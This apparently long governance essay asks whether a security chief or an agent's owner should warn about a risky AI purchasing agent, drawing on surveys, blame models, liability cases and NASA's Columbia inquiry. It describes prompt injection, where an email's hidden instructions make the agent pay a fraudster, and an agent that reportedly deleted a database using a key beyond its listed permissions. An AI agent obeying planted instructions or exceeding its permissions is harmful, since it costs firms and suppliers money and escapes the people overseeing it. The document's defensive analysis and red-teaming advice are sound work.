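The purchasing agent's benefits are visible every day. Invoices go out the same afternoon, and the agent owner can report the hours saved. The harm may never come, and if it does, it may fall on a supplier. A clerk who wants to pause the agent is asking colleagues to give up these benefits to prevent a harm they can't see, and if the pause works, the clerk will have no evidence that it did.

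Colleagues may well see the clerk as an obstacle. Intelligent CISO reports on a survey of 1,250 office staff by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents. Of those surveyed, 77% saw their company's AI restrictions as limiting, and 66% had used AI tools at work while believing that company policy forbade it. Among those who admitted using such tools, 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. An employee who sees an unapproved agent do something alarming may therefore have to admit breaking a rule to report it.

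### Pressure to approve

In March 2026 TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, published a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers (*Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up*, 2026). In it, 67% said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but said the wish to keep pace with competitors and internal demand had overridden them.

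Business managers feel this pressure as well as security staff. The Daily Tribune's *Firms rush AI rollout despite security risks* (2026) reports that, among 200 respondents in the Philippines, 72% of business leaders and 67% of IT leaders had felt it. The five-point difference means little in a sample that small. "Pressured" is also a vague word, and the 67% of respondents worldwide who reported it could have meant anything from a chief executive's order to a colleague's impatient email. The question covered AI in general, not agents specifically, and Trend Micro sells AI security products.

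Pressure to play down security risks predates AI agents. Trend Micro's *90% of IT Decision Makers Believe Organizations Compromise on Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that 82% of respondents had felt pressured to play down the severity of cyber risks to their board. In Trend Micro's *The CISO Credibility Gap* (2024), 79% of security leaders had felt this pressure. Of these, 43% said it was because they were seen as repetitive or nagging, and 42% because they were seen as overly negative. A third said the board had dismissed them out of hand, according to Trend Micro's *IT Security Leaders Are Failing to Close a Boardroom Credibility Gap* (2024).

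Other evidence is more encouraging. This Week Health's *CISOs under pressure from boards to downplay cyber risk* compares the 2024 survey with one by Proofpoint, another security company, in which 84% of security chiefs reported better understanding with their boards, up from 62% a year earlier. The two results are compatible, because a board can understand a risk and still prefer that it be presented as less worrying.

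In a 2025 survey by the security company VikingCloud, published through Business Wire, 48% of cybersecurity leaders had failed to report a material incident to their executives or board in the past year. The main reasons included fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public (44%) and fear of a punitive response (40%). Legal experts quoted in SC Media's *Survey finds half of cyber leaders withhold breach reports* cautioned that the survey was narrow and lacked details such as company size.

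Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,201 IT and security professionals. Of those who had experienced a breach or incident in the past year, 55.2% said they were told to keep it confidential although they believed the authorities should know. Sussman (2026), in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*, writes that only about half the sample had experienced one, so the 55.2% is roughly 28% of everyone surveyed. Staff who keep a breach from a regulator may still tell their boss, which allows the company to repair the fault.

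A less publicised result from the same survey is more relevant to warnings inside a company. Among managers, 57.8% thought they had full visibility into employees' use of AI, compared with 45.9% of practitioners. Only 0.5% of managers said they had no visibility, compared with 4.5% of practitioners. With about 600 people in each group, the larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Bad news failing to reach managers would produce this pattern, although managers may also define "full visibility" more loosely.

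### Reluctance with nobody to fear

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when nobody will punish them, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation for their silence. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had participants take a message asking a stranger to phone home about either good or bad news. Participants with good news were more likely to mention what kind of news it was, while those with bad news tended to pass on only the request to phone. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* (short for keeping "mum about undesirable messages") explains that Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude other influences, including the stranger's past behaviour and any obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

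*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a 1979 field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The finders did not know the addressees. In every city except Madrid, they returned more of the cards carrying good news than of those carrying bad news, but only when the news was important. This suggests that people may not overcome their reluctance when it matters most. But the finders may have been keen to deliver important good news, and no more reluctant than usual to deliver bad news.

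How an organisation can help people speak up depends on why they hesitate. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people that compared good and bad news across face-to-face conversation, text messages and email. People were more reluctant to share bad news, whatever the channel, and their reluctance was more consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient than earlier work had suggested. Anonymous reporting should help a great deal if people mostly worry about how they will look, but it would do less about the discomfort of upsetting an agent owner who is proud of the project.

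Studies of software projects come closer to the clerk's situation. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001), Smith, Keil and Depledge had participants play someone who knew a project was in trouble. They varied how much damage its failure would do and how much wrongdoing was involved. Both affected whether participants thought the trouble ought to be reported, and this influenced their willingness to report it. An agent with excessive permissions rates low on both until there is an incident, because the damage is hypothetical and nobody has behaved unethically.

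Project managers also bias what they do report. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed project managers and found bias in 60% of status reports. The bias was about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, which would make roughly 40% of reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. A security chief who relies on such reports will hear too little about problems on average, but can't correct for this by assuming that every project is worse than reported.

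### Unspoken rules about speaking up

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) argues that whole organisations can be silent, as well as timid individuals. Employees who compare experiences can come to share a belief that speaking up is unwise. The article presents a theoretical model and doesn't measure how common this is. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a plainer account of the same idea, attributes the silence to beliefs that speaking up would bring negative repercussions and that it would make no difference. Of the working MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work, though a single occasion in a career would be enough to count.

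People keep quiet as much because they think reporting is futile as because they are afraid. A clerk with a secure job and a kind boss may still not report a problem with an AI agent if the last three people who complained about it got a ticket number and no further response.

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) identifies five beliefs about speaking up at work: criticising a process means criticising the boss behind it, one needs solid data or a solution before speaking, one shouldn't go over the boss's head, one shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, and speaking up damages careers. Detert and Edmondson interviewed staff at a large corporation, then used a survey to see whether the beliefs were common elsewhere. In two further studies, they built questionnaire measures of the five beliefs and showed that these helped to explain silence beyond what other known factors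 could.

A clerk who has seen an AI agent make two odd payments may have several reasons to keep quiet, even if nobody has threatened them. Two payments are not solid data, and the clerk has no solution to offer. The agent may be the team leader's favourite project, and the person who can stop it is above the team leader. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

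People can stay silent even about plain facts. In slides from a talk, Edmondson (2023) quotes a recent MBA graduate's account of a meeting about mergers, where the head of a business unit praised the purchase of a company the firm had never bought. The business development team was present and didn't correct him.

Warning signs from AI agents are rarely plain. Park and Tangirala (2025) write in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem* that employees are less likely to speak up about ambiguous threats, partly because they are overloaded and partly because they leave the judgement to their leaders. According to Georgia Tech, the research drew on interviews, field studies and experiments with more than 1,400 participants. IIMB's *Unnoticed Problems and Overlooked Opportunities* adds that employees may overlook problems precisely when they trust their managers, because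 they assume that capable managers are already dealing with any problems. A company that follows the usual advice to build trust could therefore end up with staff who feel safe reporting problems but don't look for them.

If the clerk tells the team leader, the team leader may feel even less safe passing the warning on. Allwork.Space's *Middle Managers Feel The Least Safe At Work, New Global Study Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 1,160 managers in which middle managers felt less safe admitting mistakes or sharing bad news than either senior executives or their own teams.

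### What happened to people who objected

In two studies from 2023, both more about ethics than security, researchers interviewed people who had noticed a problem in software and tried to address it. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 survey responses from software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited people who had ethical concerns, so the study can't show how common any experience is, but it describes in detail what happened when someone objected.

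One engineer raised two concerns about software errors, and only the first was taken seriously. It was a possible fault in simulations of construction cranes. Several cranes had been in well-publicised accidents, everyone was on edge, and a large investigation traced the fault to a data entry error. The second concern was a feature that rounded the coordinates of properties and could wrongly deny people insurance. The engineer suggested adding a "maybe" answer for properties on the boundary. The client replied that she didn't care, the engineer's manager threatened to fire him if he didn't build the feature as ordered, and he quit. The company stood to suffer from the crane error, while the rounding error would have hurt homeowners.

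Other interviewees had less freedom to quit. Some had families to support, and one pointed out that Indian engineers on US work visas often have to find a new job quickly or leave the country. Another said a director had told him that the aid sector was small and his career in it was more or less over. Friendly managers as well as hostile ones made objecting harder. One interviewee found it easier to escalate a concern when working remotely because he cared less what the manager thought.

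Objecting sometimes worked. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told a manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Quitting was less reliable. One person turned down a contract on ethical grounds, but the company hired somebody else, and the person wondered whether taking the job and doing it badly would have been better.

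*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on responsible AI or studied it, mostly at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly to responsible AI staff, but trouble arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of somebody's launch, and another interviewee called it "a risky thing" to be loud about putting on the brakes. A third had left a company after realising that, if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to deliver the news without protection.

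The burden of proof also fell on the person objecting. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to find evidence that slowing the product down would lose less money than leaving it alone. The evidence had to almost predict the future, and he never saw any that was good enough during his internship. Some interviewees got further by avoiding the word "ethics" and offering to help make a better product. Many found that teams accepted suggestions more readily early in development than just before a launch.

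It is hard to tell which way the sample is biased. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so those with the most to lose may be missing. People with a grievance may also have been the most willing to talk. Security staff are probably better placed to raise concerns than these interviewees, several of whom cited security and privacy reviews as the kind of formal process that AI ethics lacked. A security chief who can refuse to sign off a launch doesn't have to rely on winning colleagues over.

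Regret seems widespread even among people who never objected. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers surveyed had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

### Who bears the loss

The crane and the insurance feature illustrate an argument that the security researcher Ross Anderson made in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He thought bad incentives caused insecure systems at least as much as bad technology did, because the people who could protect a system were often not the people who suffered when it failed.

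His main example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Because the European banks could dismiss complaints, they had little reason to treat them as warnings. They grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud although they spent less on security, because they spent the money where it helped.

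Anderson also explained why software companies released products before they were secure. In a market where most customers end up with the same supplier, launching first matters more than security, so it was rational to ship early and fix the product later. Someone who asks for a delay is asking the company to risk losing the market. Vendors of AI agents may be in a similar position, although business customers can usually switch models more easily than they could switch operating systems in 2001.

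### The responder's choice

Even when a firm would bear the whole loss, the person who has to act on a warning may have different incentives from the firm. Suppose an alert about the purchasing agent has a 5% chance of being serious. Stopping the agent would cost the firm 10 in late payments and staff time, while an attack would cost it 1,000. Letting the agent run has an expected cost of 50, so the firm should stop it.

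The responder on duty doesn't pay either of those costs, but does get the blame. Suppose a needless stop brings blame of 10, because the whole purchasing department notices it, and a missed attack brings only 100, because many people share responsibility for it. With a 95% chance that the stop is needless, the expected blame is 9.5 for stopping (95% of 10) and 5 for doing nothing (5% of 100), so the responder lets the agent run. If the company cuts the blame for a needless stop from 10 to 4, the expected blame for stopping falls to 3.8, and the responder stops the agent.

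| Who is choosing | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of letting it run | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that bears the whole loss | 10 | 50 | Stop |
| Responder, blame of 10 for a needless stop | 9.5 | 5 | Let it run |
| Responder, blame of 4 for a needless stop | 3.8 | 5 | Stop |
| Firm that bears a tenth of the loss | 10 | 5 | Let it run |

The last row shows Anderson's problem. If suppliers bear 900 of the 1,000 loss, the firm itself is better off letting the agent run, and changing how much the responder is blamed won't change that.

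More generally, if *p* is the chance that the alert is serious, *S* the blame for a needless stop and *M* the blame for a missed attack, the responder stops the agent only when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *M*)

With blame of 10 and 100, the responder acts only when the chance is above 9.1%. The firm wants to stop at anything above 1%, so the responder ignores every alert between 1% and 9.1%. Cutting *S* to 4 lowers the responder's threshold to 3.8%, which is low enough for the responder to act on this alert but not on one with a 2% chance. *S* would have to fall to about 1 to match the firm's threshold.

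A company could instead raise the blame for missed attacks. If the chance of an attack is 5%, blame above 190 would persuade the responder to act. But harsher blame also gives people more reason to hide a missed attack, which fits the fear of punitive responses in the VikingCloud survey. Hiding attacks weakens the incentive to act. If only half of missed attacks are ever traced to the responder, the expected blame for doing nothing falls from 5 to 2.5, and even the reduced blame for a needless stop would be enough to deter the responder from acting.

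These numbers are invented, and people don't calculate their blame so precisely. Still, some evidence suggests that companies blame too freely. Psych Safety's *Strategies for Learning from Failure* summarises a paper in which executives told Edmondson that only 2–5% of failures in their organisations were blameworthy, but that 70–90% were treated as if they were. A needless stop based on a sensible reading of the evidence would not deserve blame.

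### Reasons to exaggerate

Some people, most obviously security vendors, gain from sounding the alarm. Vendors also paid for the surveys on people keeping quiet about risks. Their customers seem aware of this conflict of interest. Munshaw, in *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026*, reports that only 5% of 5,000 surveyed IT and security decision-makers fully trusted their security vendors, though a security vendor, Sophos, commissioned that survey too.

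Security departments compete for money too. A survey of 517 security-focused technology leaders by the research firm ETR (2026) found that protecting generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the top priority for security budgets. A security chief who wants some of that money has a motive to exaggerate the danger of the purchasing agent. A real danger would also attract money, so the spending doesn't show that anyone has exaggerated. Exaggerating is also risky, because many boards already think their security leaders nag. In Trend Micro's 2024 survey, 46% said they had gained credibility when they could measure the business value of their work.

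Too little blame is also a problem. A responder who faces no consequences for needless stops will stop the agent on any alert, even one with a 0.1% chance of being serious. In that case, the firm loses 10 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

A responder who gets every decision right can still look like an alarmist. If each alert has a 5% chance of being real, an average of 19 in 20 stops will be needless, and there is about a 36% chance that the first 20 all will be. After 20 needless stops, the purchasing department will probably think the responder overreacts.

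By some accounts, false alarms are getting more common. TechInformed reports that 71% of respondents in the Check Point survey had seen an increase in false positives, while only 22% rated their web application firewalls and similar tools effective against prompt injection. More alerts can make a company less safe even if a few of the extra ones are real. Suppose the purchasing agent produces 100 alerts a year, of which five are serious, and the responder, now facing the reduced blame of 4, stops the agent every time. The company then buys a more sensitive detector, which adds 300 alerts, one of them for a real attack. If the responder can't tell the new alerts from the old ones, the chance that an alert is serious drops from 5% to 1.5%. The company would still want the agent stopped each time, but 1.5% is below the responder's threshold of 3.8%, so the responder ignores all 400 alerts and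 misses all six attacks.

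## Whether the security chief or the agent's owner should give the warning

It matters whether the responder who ignores those 400 alerts reports to the security chief or to the agent's owner. The security chief's team knows how attacks happen, sees every department and can usually get a hearing from the board. The owner's team knows what the purchasing agent is for, asked for its permissions and takes credit for the hours it saves. Either the chief or the owner could reasonably be given the duty to warn, but the case for each rests on assumptions that often don't hold in practice.

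### What the security chief can see and do

Suppose an attacker sends one hostile email each to the purchasing agent, an agent in personnel and an agent that answers customers. Each owner sees a single odd message and may well dismiss it, while a security chief who sees all three has good reason to suspect a campaign. The chief's team is also more likely to notice when one agent's tools together form Willison's lethal trifecta.

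The security chief can give the warning only if they know about the agents. Michael Isensee, a partner at KPMG, says many companies still see the security chief as a blocker, so projects go ahead without them. Slow reviews have the same effect. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations apply reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. AWS gains from faster approval because it sells the computing that such experiments run on, but KPMG, which advises security chiefs, describes much the same problem.

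A security chief who knows about an agent may still be unable to stop it. In a survey by Cybersecurity Insiders, only 23% of organisations enforced AI security at the moment an AI system acts. Another 31% relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, and 11% had no enforcement at all. A chief with only a written policy can tell the purchasing department to switch off its agent, but has to rely on the department to do it. The survey also found that 91% of organisations learn what an agent did only after it has acted. The delay could be seconds or weeks, and even an hour can be too long if the agent has made a payment.

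### How boards receive the warning

Access to the board is less useful if directors can't judge what they hear. For *Cyber security is a dark art*, Da Silva and Jensen (2022) interviewed 15 security chiefs and six senior leaders, mostly at multinationals based in the UK, between October 2019 and July 2020. They compare the chief to a soothsayer, who reads signs that nobody else understands and may suffer for bringing bad news. One chief described the job as a "dark art".

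The senior leaders mostly trusted their security chiefs without being able to check them. A non-executive director said that board members would never have deep expertise but had to know which questions to ask. A chief executive described judging in the moment whether somebody was "bullshitting". One security chief stressed that chiefs need to be honest because it would be "very easy to mislead" a board that doesn't know enough.

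Bad news was also unwelcome. One security chief's boss had once been "very angry" when presented with cyber risk, and a finance chief implied they would rather not hear about such things. Another security chief went to board meetings only when something was going wrong. A chief executive wanted to avoid constant "shroud-waving" because people stop taking it seriously.

Boards have some reason to discount security chiefs' warnings. The chiefs thought they would lose their jobs after a serious failure, and Da Silva and Jensen argue that this insecurity encourages self-serving behaviour, which they call "cyber sophistry". A chief who predicts ever more sophisticated threats is harder to replace. One chief described using war games to terrify the executive committee. If the same chief later warns that the purchasing agent could pay a fraudster, the executives may suspect that the chief is trying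 to frighten them again.

Da Silva and Jensen would rather have boards treat the security chief as a weather forecaster, who advises on the level of risk and doesn't promise safety. For the purchasing agent, the chief might estimate a 5% chance of losing more than €100,000 to a diverted payment this year. The board can weigh that risk against the hours the agent saves, but it would need many such forecasts to tell whether the chief tends to exaggerate.

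The study is small and predates today's agents. Da Silva and Jensen found participants through professional contacts. The interviewer was a practising security chief, which probably made other chiefs franker but may also have made the researchers more sympathetic to them.

### What the agent's owner knows

An owner can often spot trouble that no security tool would flag. If a purchasing agent pays a supplier that the department dropped in March, the payment may look normal to the security team because the account is on file and the amount is within the limit. A contract renewal that nobody asked for may look normal too, and only someone who knows what the agent's task was would recognise it as a mistake.

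The owner's profits from the agent also bear on who should give the warning. Ross Anderson argued, from the case of cash machines, that people look after a system better when they pay for its failures. Suppose the purchasing department wants to raise the amount its agent can pay without approval from €1,000 to €10,000. This would save €30,000 a year in staff time and add €45,000 a year in expected losses. If a central account covers the losses, the department gains €30,000 a year from a change that costs the company €15,000 overall. If the department covers them from its own budget, the owner has good reason to keep the limit at €1,000.

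Charging the department works less well for rare disasters. If a large loss has a 5% chance of happening each year and the owner changes jobs after three years, the owner has about an 86% chance of leaving before it happens. A sensible owner could collect three years of savings and leave the risk to a successor.

Owners also judge their own projects. Snow and colleagues found that project managers' status reports tend to be too optimistic, and an owner who won a budget by promising savings has a motive to dismiss two odd payments as minor early problems. Owners may also know less about their agents than the argument assumes. Many have no technical training, and even an owner at PocketOS who had carefully read the list of approved permissions wouldn't have learned from it about the key that the agent reportedly used to delete the database.

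### Who companies say is in charge

Survey results on who is responsible differ widely, mostly because the questions differ. Acuvity (2025), a company that sells AI security, surveyed 275 executives. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) presents the same results with the exact wording of the question: "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?"

| Who has primary responsibility | Share of respondents |
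|---|---|
| Chief information officer or IT department | 29% |
| Chief data officer | 17.4% |
| Infrastructure or operations team | 15% |
| Security chief or security department | 14.5% |
| Chief technology officer or engineering | 12.3% |
| Shared | 10.1% |

Security chiefs came fourth, which both companies stress, but they were only half a point, or about one respondent, behind third place and about eight respondents behind second. The IT department's lead is more solid, at roughly 80 respondents against 40. In many companies, though, the security chief reports to the chief information officer, so some of those 80 may have had the security team in mind. Proofpoint also writes that chief information officers "control 29% of AI security decisions", but the question was about responsibility, and nobody counted decisions.

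The survey's published answers don't include the department that uses the AI. They can't show how often an agent's owner is in charge, even though the owner is one of the two candidates for giving the warning.

A Cloud Security Alliance paper wrongly attributes the 29% and the 14.5% to HiddenLayer, another AI security company, and gives a figure of 22% for chief technology officers. HiddenLayer's announcement of its survey (2026) contains no such breakdown, while the first two numbers match Acuvity's exactly. Acuvity's figure for chief technology officers is 12.3%. HiddenLayer did report that 73% of 250 IT and security leaders had internal conflict over who owns AI security controls, but "conflict" could mean anything from a prolonged dispute to a single disagreement.

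Security chiefs give a very different account. In Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 650 of them, 96% said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. (The Cloud Security Alliance paper also uses this survey, but presents what the chiefs reported about their staff's burnout as their own.) Splunk concludes that chiefs are "the de facto AI policy leaders", but 96% of them could have some responsibility even if few have the main responsibility. If so, the security chief at most companies shares responsibility for AI with several other people.

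All three surveys asked about AI security in general, so a company could have a clear answer and still have nobody in charge of a particular agent.

### What personal liability does to candour

Many security chiefs also worry about their own legal liability for security incidents (78% in Splunk's survey, up from 56% a year earlier). Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* links the trend to changes in how chiefs document risks and talk to boards. But the survey figure measures only worry, which could lead a chief to write more down or less, and two American cases give reasons for both.

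In 2016, when Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief, hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Sullivan tried to cover up the breach while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber's data security. A jury convicted him of obstructing justice and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime, and in 2023 a judge gave him three years' probation. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November, as the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) records. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June, so the conviction stands.

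Sullivan's lawyers argued that the government had never before prosecuted an individual over how a company handled a cybersecurity incident, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025). But the charges were about concealment, so the case gives security chiefs a strong reason not to hide a breach and little reason to fear reporting one promptly.

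The case of Timothy Brown is more worrying for security chiefs who speak candidly. Brown was security chief at SolarWinds, a software company that disclosed a major cyberattack in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued him and the company. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses.

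In July 2024 a court dismissed most of the claims but let a few narrow fraud claims against Brown about security disclosures go ahead, as Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) explains. The SEC dropped those claims on 20 November 2025 and can't bring them again. But it says in its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), that the decision was discretionary and doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case, so other security chiefs can't count on the same treatment.

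Suppose the purchasing company's security chief writes to the board in March that the agent can pay any account. In May the company assures investors that it has strict controls on payments, and in July an attacker diverts €2 million. If the chief approved the May statement, the March memo is evidence that the chief knew it was misleading, but if the chief had no part in the statement, the memo is evidence of a proper warning. An honest chief is therefore safest putting the warning in writing and objecting to any public statement that contradicts it. A nervous chief may prefer to raise the problem by phone to avoid leaving evidence, but the board can forget a phone call much more easily than a memo.

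Splunk surveyed the security chiefs in July and August 2025, before the SEC dropped its case, so some of their worry about legal liability may have faded. Fear of a backlash is also a deterrent, and 53% of respondents in HiddenLayer's survey admitted having withheld breach reports because of it.

No business manager was a defendant in either Sullivan's case or Brown's. If that pattern holds, the security chief bears the legal risk of an agent while the agent's owner gets the savings, which is nearly the opposite of what Anderson would recommend.

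### The problem of many hands

An investigator could find that many people contributed to a diverted payment. The vendor sold a model that attackers can fool. A developer connected it to the mailbox, and the agent's owner asked for it to make payments without approval. The security team agreed because the amounts were small. A clerk saw two odd payments and told only the team leader. Each can truthfully say that the loss would not have happened without someone else's mistake.

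The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The person at the top may not have known about the problem or been able to prevent it, so it may be wrong to blame them. Blaming the whole organisation gives no particular person a reason to act differently next time.

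Thompson preferred to judge people individually, by whether their actions or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they had an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion. On this view, several people can be responsible for the same loss, and one person's guilt doesn't reduce another's. The clerk who told only the team leader might have a partial excuse, because the clerk had no authority over the agent. An owner who never asked what the agent could do would have a weak excuse, because the owner could have found out.

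This standard helps to assign blame afterwards, but a company also wants somebody to speak up in time, and sharing the duty can make that less likely. Suppose the security chief has a 30% chance of noticing a problem with the purchasing agent and a 90% chance of giving a warning after noticing it. The owner has an 80% chance of noticing but only a 40% chance of giving a warning. Alone, the chief would warn the company 27% of the time and the owner 32%. If both keep watch independently, the chance that at least one gives a warning is

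1 − (0.73 × 0.68)

or about 50%. But if each expects the other to speak and becomes half as likely to do so, it drops to 27%, which is worse than leaving the job to the owner alone.

The company can do better than any of these by combining the owner's knowledge with the chief's willingness to speak. If everything the purchasing department would notice goes to the security team automatically, the chance of a warning is 80% × 90%, or 72%. These numbers are invented, but splitting the work so that each does what they are good at seems more useful than choosing between them.

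### Dividing the duties for the purchasing agent

One way to do this is to give each duty a single named holder.

| Duty | Holder | Part played by others |
|---|---|---|
| Approving permissions | Agent owner, within limits set by the security chief | The chief must agree to anything beyond the limits |
| Reading the logs | A named security analyst | Accounts staff send the analyst any payment that doesn't match |
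| Switching the agent off | The analyst on duty, for up to 24 hours | The owner may also stop it; restarting it needs both owner and chief |
| Telling the board | Security chief | The owner adds a written reply |

The owner approves ordinary permissions because a chief who had to approve everything would soon cause the month-long waits that lead teams to work in secret. According to Markovic, the bank Bradesco sorts its AI projects by asking whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The combination of answers determines the risk level and the controls. Under a similar scheme, the purchasing manager could let the agent read another folder of contracts the same afternoon, but would need the chief's agreement before letting it pay new accounts or email outsiders.

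Like OpenAI, AWS advises giving an agent more freedom only as it proves reliable. AWS also says the company should stay able to take that freedom back, and recommends setting the limits outside the agent. The owner could then approve a change but could not remove the limit on new accounts by rewriting the agent's instructions.

The analyst reads the logs because the agent's owner has a motive to explain odd payments away. But the analyst doesn't know which suppliers the department has dropped, so accounts staff have to pass on mismatches without first deciding whether they are serious. That also makes reporting easier for the clerk, who no longer needs solid data or a solution first.

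The analyst on duty can stop the agent because an attack may come when the owner is unavailable, such as on a Friday evening. The 24-hour limit keeps the disruption from a needless stop fairly small. The owner and the security chief must both agree to restart the agent, since the owner will usually want it back too soon and the chief may be in no hurry. If they can't agree, the agent stays off and the dispute goes to someone senior to both.

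The security chief should report on the agent at regular board meetings, so that directors don't hear about it only when something has gone wrong. Hearing the owner's reply as well helps directors notice if the chief is exaggerating the risks or the owner is being too optimistic. A small company may have to give several of these duties to one person, but at least one person besides the owner should read the agent's logs.

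Suppose an email with hidden instructions gets the agent to send two payments to a fraudster's account. If nobody was responsible for approving the agent's permissions, the analyst sees the payments but has no record of whether the agent is allowed to pay new accounts. The agent has paid new accounts before, so the analyst assumes somebody approved it.

The logs contain evidence of the fraud from the first minute, but if nobody reads them, the first warning comes when the real supplier phones after 30 days to ask for payment. By then the agent may have paid the fraudster many more times.

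If nobody is allowed to switch the agent off, the analyst who spots the first payment on Friday evening can only leave the owner a message. The owner's deputy sees it and assumes security will deal with it, but the analyst has no authority to do so, and the second payment goes out on Saturday.

A company may handle the incident quite well even if it has no one to tell the board. The analyst stops the agent after the first payment, the owner tightens its permissions, and the department writes off the loss. At its next meeting, the board sees only the hours saved and approves the same agent, with the old permissions, for three more subsidiaries.

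## Whether warnings need people outside the chain of command

Even in a company that fills all four roles, the security chief and the agent's owner both answer to a chief executive who sets their budgets, can replace them, and wants the purchasing agent to succeed. Some people therefore think a company also needs warnings from people whose pay and prospects don't depend on the product.

Suppose the chief and the owner together would give a warning 72% of the time, as in the example of combining their strengths, but the chief executive talks them out of half of these warnings before the board hears them. The board then has a 36% chance of being warned. An independent reviewer has only a 25% chance of noticing the problem, but tells the board 90% of the time if they do. If the reviewer looks separately, the chance that the board hears from somebody rises to about 50%. The reviewer helps a lot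 despite knowing much less than the other two, because the chief executive can't stop the reviewer's warning. But if the reviewer learns about the agent only from reports that the chief executive has approved, the chance stays at 36%.

### How NASA's safety offices lost their independence

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. NASA told the investigators in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". But the investigators found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without proper analysis, and that the safety organisation had mostly stayed silent.

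Part of the reason was that NASA's safety offices got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Congress had ordered NASA to create these separate offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. After the Challenger disaster, a commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety. NASA set up the office but didn't give its head that authority. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, complained that safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their funds from the activities they were checking. NASA had not changed this by the time Columbia was lost.

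A team of engineers studied the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit. They had the right expertise, but their charter was vague and they had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The investigators considered this the main reason communication was so poor.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority responsible for technical requirements and every waiver of them. Stephen Turcotte, one of its members, told Warwick that the "programme should not be deciding its own margins". According to SpaceRef, NASA put the new authority in its chief engineer's office, which was outside the shuttle programme's chain of management but still part of NASA. The board also wanted an independent safety function with the power to halt preparations for a flight.

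The purchasing agent's payment limit is also a technical requirement, so raising it from €1,000 to €10,000 is a waiver. Under the investigators' principle, someone outside the purchasing department should decide whether to grant it. A company also repeats NASA's mistake if its security team has to bill each review to the department that wants the agent.

The comparison with the shuttle has two limits. The shuttle flew only a few times a year, so an authority could rule on every waiver, while a company may change its agents' tools every week. The investigators also studied only one agency, which had just lost a shuttle, so they could explain how weak safety offices contributed to that loss but not how often organisations with strong ones avoid disaster.

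### Teams that attack the company's own agents

Some companies pay people to attack their systems and find flaws before criminals do, a practice called red teaming. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Google's incident investigators advise companies to include prompt injection in these exercises. A team testing the purchasing agent could send it invoices with hidden instructions, try to get it to leak a competitor's prices, and check whether the approval rule blocks payments to new accounts.

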